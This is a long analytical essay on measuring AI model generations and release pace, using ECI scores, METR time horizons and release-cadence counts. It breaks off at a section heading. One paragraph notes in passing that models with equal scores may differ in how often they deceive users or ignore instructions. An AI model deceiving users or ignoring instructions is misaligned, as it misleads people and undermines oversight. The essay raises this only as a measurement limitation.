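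The results also depend on how a model answers, however. If one model refuses to give a date and another guesses, their measured accuracy will differ even if both learned the same facts. A model may also have learned about a recent death but answer that the date is in the future. Similar curves are therefore stronger evidence that two models share a base than different curves are that they don't, since two unrelated base models are unlikely to have the same gaps in knowledge by chance.

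Together, these clues give a tentative list of OpenAI's new base models. The list omits GPT-4 Turbo because its lower price alone does not establish that it used a new base model.

| First release on an apparently new base model | Days since the row above | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | OpenAI's description of its training |
| GPT-4o | 426 | Much lower price and higher speed |
| GPT-4.5 | 290 | OpenAI called it its largest model |
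| GPT-5.2 | 287 | Later cutoff and different recall |
| GPT-5.5 | 133 | Later cutoff, higher price and hint about size |
| GPT-6 Astra | 133 | New tier above Sol |

The average interval is 254 days, compared with 635 days for whole-number releases over the same period. The last row is the least certain because a new product tier can use an existing base model. If Astra shared its base with GPT-5.5, the series would end with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

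OpenAI's log-perplexity chart offers a rare check on these inferences, with mixed results. Analysts had thought GPT-5.3-Codex almost certainly shared GPT-5.2's base model, because the two had the same price and cutoff. But Mowshowitz thinks the improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3. Either OpenAI trained a new base model without changing the cutoff, or further mid-training improved the old one enough to lower its log-perplexity.

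The cutoff and recall tests both suggest that GPT-5.2 has a new base model, but its score on OpenAI's code prediction test was close to GPT-4's. A new pretraining run can therefore give a model newer knowledge without making it much better at predicting code, at least on that test. A new generation would begin at GPT-5.2 if counted by pretraining runs, but at GPT-5.3 or later if counted by levels of log-perplexity.

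Analysts also disagree about which release used Spud. Some say it was GPT-5.5. Others object that Spud had only recently finished pretraining as of late March 2026, which left about a month for post-training before GPT-5.5 launched on 23 April. Analysts can use outside evidence to group models that are probably related, but they cannot yet tell exactly which release introduced each new base model.

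## Counting by measured capability

Under a capability rule, a new generation begins when the best available model has gained a fixed amount on some measure of ability, regardless of the model's name, base model or training compute. Unlike log-perplexity, test scores also reflect post-training and reasoning, so the rule can count a model like o1 as a new generation. The hard part is finding a measure that works for both GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, because models reach top marks on most tests within a few years.

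### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those results cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the method can still compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models share benchmarks with each of them.

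The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73% if α is 1 and 95% if α is 3. Software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

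Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, so only differences between capabilities are meaningful. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Because the scores are all fitted together, new data can also change an old model's score. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an Epoch AI table covering models up to December 2025 and 126.2 in the Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026. Small shifts like this can change which model ranks first. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the older table but slightly behind it in the September data.

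### The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting the scale in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", using two models that many people have tried. That jump is 24.2 points on the older table's scores and took 877 days, or about 10 points a year.

More recent progress has been faster. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without built-in reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated the later pace at about 15 points a year. At 14 to 15 points a year, a step of 24.2 points takes 1.6 to 1.7 years instead of 2.4.

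Most of the gain in the original step came in its second half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-scoring model in June 2024, came 464 days after GPT-4 and scored only about four points higher. The other 20 points came over the next 413 days.

The size of the step is uncertain because GPT-4 has results on fewer of the tests that matter today. In the September data, the 90% interval for its score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the step could be from 20 to 29 points. At 14 points a year, that is 1.4 to 2.1 years. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores about four points lower than the March original, which reflects either a real decline or noise in the early scores.

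GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. The previous record was 163, according to the AI software company MindStudio. Astra came 392 days after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, which is about 0.7 of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Its score was close to the 165.3 that Epoch AI's trend line implied for its launch date, and within the 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

By this rule, GPT-6 was not yet a full generation beyond GPT-5. But the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 step is an arbitrary unit, and it is the largest whole-number step the index covers. The table below uses the September scores, plus Astra's.

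| Step between whole numbers | Points gained | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 877 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 392 | 16 |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 7.0 | 237 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 16.5 | 444 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 | 19.5 | 383 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.2 | 371 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro | 17.9 | 342 | 19 |

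Six of the seven steps are between 16 and 24 points, so they vary less in points than in days. Whole version numbers may therefore track capability better than one would expect, given that companies choose them freely. Seven steps are not much evidence, though, and the Gemini rows compare models from different tiers.

Point releases are much less regular.

| Model | ECI | Points gained | Days since the row above |
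|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 3.7 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 156.2 | 2.9 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 0.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 2.2 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 2.4 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 6 | 69 |

The second-largest improvement came after one of the shortest intervals, while the longest interval brought no measurable improvement. GPT-6 Astra made the largest single gain, but the six preceding point releases had already covered 11 of the 17 points. Someone who tested only GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would see one large change, although most users had seen several small ones.

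The boundary between generations depends on which index is used. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index while using fewer tokens, and improved significantly on the company's index of coding agents. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 would hardly count as a step. Anthropic also maintains its own version of the ECI, which, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one.

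### Generations without regard to the developer

A capability rule can count models from any developer. For example, a generation could span 11.9 points, half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and begin with the first model to reach the next level. On the September scores, o1 was the first to reach 138.1, 632 days after GPT-4. GPT-5 reached 150 after another 245 days, and Claude Fable 5 reached 161.9 after another 306.

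A small change in scores could change the last of these intervals. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computation per answer, came out 47 days before Fable 5 and missed the level by 0.2 points. If it had reached the level, the interval would have been 259 days. On the July scores, both models fell short, so the generation would have begun later, though no later than the release of GPT-6 Astra. A threshold rule gives exact dates, but those dates can depend on differences far smaller than the error in the scores. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's September score was about six points wide.

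### How long a model holds the record

Epoch AI has also measured how long each model kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its launch until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were o1's at 98 days, o1-mini's at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 84. GPT-5 led for 61 days.

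The time a model spends at the top depends on the size of the next improvement as well as the pace of progress, so the change from a new best model every year to one every seven weeks does not by itself show a sevenfold acceleration. In the September data, the typical record by a reasoning model beat the previous one by 2.2 points. At 14 points a year, progress of that size takes eight weeks, which is close to the median Epoch AI found. If developers had released the same progress in steps of seven points, each record would have lasted six months.

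The record also changes more often when rivals are closer in capability. Suppose two developers each release a better model every six months. If one is a year behind the other, only the leader sets records, and the record changes every six months. If the second developer catches up and releases its models midway between the leader's, the record changes every three months, even if neither developer releases models more often.

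The leading developers are close enough for this to matter. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate they estimated, 0.55 units a year. According to Epoch AI, even models with freely downloadable weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

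According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the chart shows both how long other companies needed to match GPT-4, an unusually strong model when it launched, and that competition has since become much fiercer, with faster but smaller jumps.

But competition between companies explains only part of the turnover. The September data has 13 record-holders among reasoning models, from o1-mini to Fable 5, so the lead changed 12 times. In seven of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. Five of the 13 record-holders were "pro" versions, such as o3-pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The leads were short partly because OpenAI released each improvement separately.

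Epoch AI also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and GPT-4 Turbo had fallen 0.2 points short of GPT-4. If GPT-4 Turbo had scored slightly higher, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 237 days, from its launch to GPT-4 Turbo's. Epoch AI says several later leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

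When scores are close, the order can even reverse later, as happened to the two best models of mid-2026. The June scores come from the news site ProPakistani, which reported them when Fable 5 first appeared on the index.

| Edition in 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 160 | 161 | Fable 5 |
| July | 161.3 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| September | 161.7 | 162.5 | Fable 5 |

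Epoch AI's record analysis used the July scores, so it counted GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader and did not include Fable 5. It also has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which may have been stronger than GPT-5.5 Pro and which selected partners were already using when GPT-5.5 Pro took the record.

### Doublings of the time horizon

METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon. METR gives a model tasks for which it knows how long skilled people take, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against those times. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

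METR (2026), the Time Horizon 1.1 update to the test suite, gives GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings (log₂ 61), one every 148 days. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but cutting GPT-5's value by the full 20% would still leave 5.6 doublings.

The size of the step depends more on the set of tasks. Using METR's older suite, Epoch AI reported a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 4.6 doublings. This fits the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the ECI, that five index points correspond to roughly one doubling. By that rule, 24.2 points would be 4.8 doublings.

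People can picture a task that takes three and a half hours more easily than they can interpret 150 index points. But the time horizon can't yet show when the next generation arrives. Another 5.9 doublings from GPT-5 would require a horizon of about 218 hours, or five and a half working weeks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 2.2 doublings beyond GPT-5, or 0.4 of a step, and possibly much further.

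Estimates below the ceiling are also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That interval is 0.6 to 4.1 doublings above GPT-5's horizon.

The measured gain also depends on the required success rate. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12, or 1.3 doublings, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes, or half a doubling. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone deciding how much work to hand over without checking it, because it measures the length of task the model can finish fairly reliably.

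METR also doesn't test every release, and it measures some models long after launch. Metavert found that, as of 6 October 2026, METR's page had last logged an update on 8 May, four months before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Comparing GPT-4's gains with GPT-5's

Many users felt that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than GPT-4. The ECI can't be used to check this because its public scores begin in 2023. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for one analysis but warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

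For a simpler comparison, Epoch AI chose benchmarks for each step that were widely cited at the time and on which the older model had scored poorly. It then measured how many percentage points the newer model gained, and found large improvements for both steps.

This shows that GPT-5 was a substantial advance on GPT-4, but not whether it was a larger advance than GPT-4 was on GPT-3, because the two comparisons use different tests. Most of the tests on which GPT-3 scored above a trivial level were too easy by 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. Choosing tests that the older model did badly on also makes a large gain more likely, because it leaves more room for improvement.

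Percentage points can also mislead because, as Epoch AI notes, going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Epoch AI had no results for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used later versions, including an April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo on one mathematics test. The comparison therefore probably understates GPT-5's advance on those three tests.

METR's older suite covers all three models, so it allows a more direct comparison. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step was 5.2 doublings, averaging 197 days each, and the second was 4.6 doublings, averaging 189 days each. By this measure, GPT-5 was a slightly smaller step than GPT-4 and took slightly less time, so the pace was almost the same.

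The comparison can't be repeated on the new suite. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and it left out GPT-3 partly because the software that lets models use tools would have needed major changes.

### Equal gains, unequal consequences

Epoch AI designed its index so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But it cautions that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

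The formula behind the index shows why. In a hypothetical example, a model at 150 points completes a task 1% of the time, and each additional point adds 0.3 to the exponent in the formula. Going from 138 to 150 points raises the success rate from 0.03% to 1%, the next 12 points raise it to 27%, and another 12 raise it to 93%. If the task were breaking into a company's network, people would barely notice the first 12-point gain but would be alarmed by the next two.

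A single number also hides differences between models with similar scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A highly specialised model can score low on the index even if it excels in its own field. Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, which would raise a model's score more than its usefulness.

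For alignment researchers, the more serious limitation is that the index measures only models' performance on ability tests. Two models that score 160 could differ greatly in how often they deceive users or ignore instructions. A change in post-training might make a model less safe without changing its score, and a safety method might keep working through a 20-point gain and then fail after another two points.

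Measuring generations on a narrower scale solves part of this problem. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general one leaves out. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking could define a generation as a fixed gain on the cybersecurity index, and the intervals between generations might be quite different from those on the general index.

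## Whether the intervals have shortened

Flagship models now come out much more often than they did in 2024, both across the industry and at OpenAI and Anthropic individually. The gaps between whole-number versions have not shortened as consistently. Published counts differ on how large the change is and whether it continued through 2026, mostly because they cover different models and periods.

### Measuring a change of pace

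The usual measure is the mean gap, the time from the first launch to the last divided by the number of gaps between them. The dates in the middle cancel out, so a small error in one date hardly changes the mean, but adding or removing a launch can change it a lot. On average, each of OpenAI's six launches in 2025 came 62 days after the previous one. Leaving out GPT-4.1, which launched two days before o3, raises the average to 74 days.

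A single long gap affects the median, or middle gap, less than the mean. Anthropic's mean gap for 2024 is 156 days and its median is 124, because the 237-day gap before Claude 3 raises the mean. Some counts instead use launches per year, which is 365 divided by the mean gap.

Any of these measures can mislead at the end of a series, because the latest gap is still open. On Epoch AI's list of models that set a record on its capability index, the seven record-setters of 2025 came an average of 51 days apart. In the edition of 1 September 2026, the four record-setters of that year came 45 days apart, which looks like a slight acceleration. But the last of them, Claude Fable 5, had come out on 9 June, and no model had beaten it in the 84 days since. Including that wait gives a slowdown, from one record every 52 days in 2025 to one every 61 days in 2026 (four in 244 days).

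A gap that is still open can show a slowdown once it exceeds the previous one, but it can't show a speed-up. By 1 December 2026, 89 days had passed since GPT-6 Astra, 175 since Fable 5 and 62 since Gemini 4 Argon. All three waits are much shorter than the last gaps between whole-number versions, so it is too early to tell whether the current gaps will end up shorter or longer.

The small number of launches is a bigger problem. If a company averages four launches a year and they fall at random, it will have two or fewer in about 24% of years and six or more in about 21%. A rise from two launches to six could therefore be chance. Companies probably space their launches more evenly than this, which would reduce the role of chance, but three or four intervals are still too few to support a strong claim about a trend.

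### How more developers shorten the industry's gap

If four developers each release a model every 48 days, the industry averages one release every 12 days. With eight such developers, it averages one every six days. The industry's average interval between releases can therefore halve without any developer releasing models more often, which is called a composition effect.

The number of serious competitors has grown. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six companies with a model scoring above 50 on its Intelligence Index, when the top score was 60. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two companies at a time had held the top of that index.

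*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. Models from one family that launched on the same day count as a single release. The average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

Segreto attributes the industry figure largely to the composition effect, but his numbers for individual companies suggest a more even split. They imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 7 flagships a year in 2024 to about 23 in 2026, while all seven developers together went from 12 to about 43. Faster releases by OpenAI and Anthropic therefore account for roughly half of the increase. Some of the other five may have sped up too, so new competitors probably explain less than half.

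The composition effect also makes it risky to extrapolate the industry trend. 新智元 describes a chart that spread on X in September 2026, showing that the combined gap for OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared it and predicted a new model every day by early 2027. But a combined gap of 18 days means each company releases a model every 36 days on average, so daily releases at that pace would require 36 companies.

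Segreto projects that the industry will reach one release a day around 2029 or 2030, Anthropic around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. He warns against relying on this projection, because companies can switch from rare, large releases to frequent, small ones only once. Such projections can also quickly become outdated. In his analysis, the gap between Google's releases had widened in the first half of 2026, and on that trend Google would never have reached a daily release. Google then launched seven models between 21 July and 18 November.

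### Where the published counts disagree

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (20 June 2026) tested a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab. SwiftAlerts counted launches at five developers since early 2023 and agreed with him. Over the latest four quarters, Anthropic had six launches, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since the start of the period, and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

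The count has two weaknesses. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases to avoid rewarding "version-number inflation", but it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its zero for Meta also appears to be a mistake. Epoch AI's model table lists Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, at 152.6 points, close to the 154.6 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Segreto also omits Muse Spark, writing in July that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4. Meta did go about a year without releasing one, but Muse Spark ended that gap in April.

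SwiftAlerts and Segreto agree that Anthropic and OpenAI sped up, but Segreto's current intervals are about half as long. For Anthropic, SwiftAlerts' six launches a year average one every 61 days, while Segreto gives 29 days. For OpenAI, the figures are 73 and 35 days. They differ partly because SwiftAlerts averages over a full year and Segreto over only the first half of 2026. Segreto also seems to have counted more models. Adding Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to Anthropic's top-of-the-range launches would give an average of 31 days, close to his figure.

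Sullivan (2026), in *Fast Company*, compared the two halves of 2026. Anthropic went from releasing a flagship every 46 days to every 26 days, while OpenAI slowed from every 46 days to every 51. He found little change in the time between wholly new flagships at either company.

Sullivan classes Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as "wholly new", but treats Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as repackaged versions of earlier work. His category therefore doesn't depend on whether a model has a new whole version number. The distinction is reasonable, but two people applying it could easily produce different lists.

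Broader counts suggest that the acceleration had slowed or stopped by 2026. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, used Artificial Analysis's catalogue and found that major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward or downward trend. He also found that the median time between rises of at least three points in the best Intelligence Index score was about three and a half months. His data cover less than a year, so they can't rule out a slow acceleration.

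Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has a longer series but is a weaker source, because software compiled the data and nobody checked it. It lists 223 language models from ten labs, with an average gap between releases of 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. The 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026 were an average of 3.9 days apart, only slightly less than in 2025.

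Keenable also tracked the average of the latest five gaps between models that took the lead on one benchmark index. This average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026. The rise is consistent with Epoch AI's records, which also came less often in 2026 if the time since the latest record is counted.

The launch dates used for OpenAI and Anthropic in earlier sections give longer gaps than Segreto's count.

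| Mean gap in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Segreto | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic, from launch dates | 156 | 100 | 39 |
| OpenAI, Segreto | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI, from launch dates | 132 | 62 | 57 |

Segreto's 2026 figures stop in July, while the others run to November. Both methods show that the two companies released models much faster in 2026 than in 2024. One method shows OpenAI's gap falling by a third from 2025 to 2026, while the other shows it barely changing. OpenAI's median gap, calculated from launch dates, was 65 days in 2025 and 60 in 2026, which supports the smaller change.

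### Whether Anthropic sped up during 2026

Sullivan's figures for Anthropic are a good test because they describe a large change over a short time. He counts eight flagships by 22 September. A rate of one every 46 days gives about four in the first 181 days of the year, which leaves four for the next 84 days.

Suppose that Anthropic's pace had not changed at all. Each launch would then have had an 84 in 265 chance, or 0.317, of falling in the later period, and the expected number there would be 2.5. The probability of four or more is

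Σ C(8, k) × 0.317ᵏ × 0.683⁸⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 8

which comes to about 0.23. A company with a perfectly steady pace would therefore produce a split this uneven, or more so, almost one time in four.

By launch date, five of the eight fall in the first half of the year and three in the second, which weakens the case further. By chance, three or more would fall in the later period about half the time. Counting Fable 5 from 1 July, when Anthropic restored access to it, instead of from 9 June would produce the four-four split.

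The end date also matters. Sullivan's period ends on the day Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, so it includes the launch but none of the wait that followed. Extending it to 30 November adds Fable 5.2 and gives five launches in the first 181 days, or one every 36 days, and four in the next 153, or one every 38. Anthropic released flagships quickly throughout 2026, but there is no good evidence that it sped up within the year.

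OpenAI's figures for the same period are even more fragile, because moving one launch by 13 days turns a sharp slowdown into a speed-up. If GPT-5.6 is dated to its partner preview on 26 June, OpenAI launched four flagships in the first half of the year, or one every 45 days, and one in the 84 days from 1 July to 22 September. If GPT-5.6 is dated to its general availability on 9 July, the rates are one every 60 days and then one every 42.

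### The longer trend in flagship releases

The evidence for shorter gaps between flagship models is much stronger over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic together launched eight more models in the 658 days from the launch of GPT-4 and Claude 1 to the end of 2024. They launched 25 in the 699 days from January 2025 to the end of November 2026.

The later period contains 25 of these 33 launches. If the pace had been constant, it would have contained about 17, and by the same calculation the chance of 25 or more is about 0.4%. More competitors can't explain the increase, because the count covers the same two companies throughout. Both sped up, OpenAI from 4 launches to 12 and Anthropic from 4 to 13.

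The two companies did not speed up at the same time. OpenAI had three launches in 2024, six in 2025 and six in the first 11 months of 2026. Anthropic had three, four and nine over the same periods. Even the rise from four to nine could be due to chance, since a constant pace would produce an increase at least that large about 10% of the time. The overall increase is therefore much better established than its timing at either company.

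Usage data suggest that software developers have also been changing models faster. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that more than half of the language model requests passing through a service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, went to models less than two months old, compared with fewer than three in ten before. This measure avoids having to decide which releases count as flagships. But the service is designed to make switching between models easy, so its customers probably switch more often than most developers.

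### The trend under the other rules

There are too few whole-number gaps for a test like the one above. Google's three gaps each got shorter, but three gaps with no trend would fall in that order one time in six. OpenAI's and Anthropic's four gaps don't follow any steady order. At all three companies, the latest gap was shorter than the one before it. Without any trend, this would happen one time in eight, so it is at most a hint of acceleration.

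| Counting rule | Earlier gap, in days | Latest gap, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Flagships, Anthropic | 156 (2024 average) | 39 (2026 average) |
| Flagships, OpenAI | 132 (2024 average) | 57 (2026 average) |
| Whole numbers, GPT | 877 | 392 |
| Whole numbers, Claude | 444 | 383 |
| Whole numbers, Gemini | 342 | 316 |
| Apparent new base models, OpenAI | 426 | 133 |
| Hundredfold training compute, OpenAI | 1,020 | at least 1,358, still open |

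Of the rules in the table, only the compute rule suggests a slowdown. If no OpenAI model has yet used 100 times GPT-4's training compute, the current gap had lasted 1,358 days by 1 December 2026, a third longer than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The gaps between OpenAI's apparent base models have shortened more regularly than those in any other series. But if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 shared their base with GPT-5.5, the latest gap would have reached 222 days by 1 December and still be open, so the series would end with a slowdown.

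Under a capability rule, the interval has shortened if the best models gain points faster than before. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which would cut the time needed for any fixed gain by almost half. It also noted that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

The acceleration may be narrower than those figures suggest. In Epoch AI's comparison of several measures, the three that sped up mainly involved programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. For one of its measures, Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

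After that speed-up, the highest score rose at a steady rate until at least September 2026, but Anthropic's own models did not improve steadily. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At these rates, Anthropic would need 33% to 64% less time than before to make the same gain.

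Outsiders can't fully check this result. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of the report. Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with the result, though. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose 23.5 points in the 630 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, or 13.6 points a year. It rose another 12.5 points in the 197 days from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, or 23 points a year, 1.7 times as fast.

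Both findings can be true because Anthropic started from behind. When Opus 4.5 came out, it scored about three points below Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record. Seven months later, Fable 5 set a new record. Anthropic could therefore improve much faster than before while the best score across all companies kept rising at its usual rate.

Anthropic now leads, so any further acceleration there should also raise the industry's best score. A Globaia chart offers an early sign of this, putting Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. If GPT-5 still scores 150, as Epoch AI's convention requires, the best score rose 24 points in 459 days, or 19 points a year instead of 14. Globaia asks whether the November jump is a one-off. Its chart also puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in Epoch AI's September edition, so the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

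Releases have sped up more than capability growth has. OpenAI and Anthropic launched flagships about 2.9 times as often in 2025 and 2026 as in the period before, while Epoch AI's best score grew about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024. The periods don't match exactly, but the average flagship now seems to bring roughly a third less improvement than before.

Individual releases can differ greatly from that average. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a later version of the index, 62 versus 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The gaps before the two launches were almost equal, at 69 and 75 days.

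## Why releases come faster, and what has delayed them

OpenAI and Anthropic have launched flagships almost three times as often since January 2025 as before. They can now build several releases on one base model, and they have commercial reasons to launch often. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development, although release dates are weak evidence for this. In 2026, training pauses, a government order and two cancelled models slowed releases.

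### Several releases from one base model

A developer can repeat post-training on an existing base model much sooner than it can pretrain a new one. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, its researcher Nat McAleese said the company had made the model by scaling up the reinforcement learning behind o1. His colleague Jason Wei said the step from o1 to o3 had taken only three months, whereas pretraining had produced a new model every one to two years. Noam Brown, also at OpenAI, saw every reason to expect this trajectory to continue. Mowshowitz collected their posts in *o3 oh my*.

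The three-month gap between o1 and o3 is the 99 days between their announcements, which OpenAI made at different stages of the work. The AI safety researcher known as Davidad objected that safety testing had delayed o1's announcement, while OpenAI announced o3 before testing it. Mowshowitz put the real gap closer to four or five months. Customers waited 216 days from the release of o1-preview to o3's public release.

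If a developer finishes two models F days apart and waits w₁ days to announce the first and w₂ days to announce the second, the announcements are F + w₂ − w₁ days apart. A long wait for o1 and a short wait for o3 would therefore make progress look faster than it was. Rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q* had circulated since November 2023, so an early form of o1 may have existed for most of a year before its launch.

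Even 216 days is much shorter than the one to two years Wei gave for pretraining. OpenAI's later releases support his general point. If analysts are right that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model, OpenAI launched five models from it in 548 days, or one every 137 days on average. But OpenAI seems to have introduced new base models more often in 2026, so repeated post-training can't be the only cause of the speed-up.

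Mowshowitz expected the next jump as large as o3's to take substantially longer, unless o3 itself greatly sped up the research. Part of o3's gain came from spending more than $1,000 on some tasks, and OpenAI could not keep multiplying that cost. The easiest improvements to a new method also tend to come early. The release record doesn't show whether he was right, because OpenAI never released a full-sized o4. GPT-5 followed o3 after 113 days, but it both extended o3's method and merged two product lines.

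### Cheaper versions of a finished flagship

One finished flagship can lead to several cheaper or more specialised models, as when GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 19 days after Astra. Sullivan argues that frequent launches are therefore a poor guide to how fast the underlying technology is improving.

The developer also decides whether to launch these versions together. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day. If it had held Sol back for 19 days, as it did with GPT-6, the same two models would have had two launch dates instead of one.

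The average interval between flagship releases can depend on whether cheaper models count as flagships. Anthropic launched Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026, an average of 38 days apart. Counting only the Fable models doubles the average to 77 days but leaves out Opus 5.5, which outscored Fable 5.1 on most tests.

### Competition and stock-market listings

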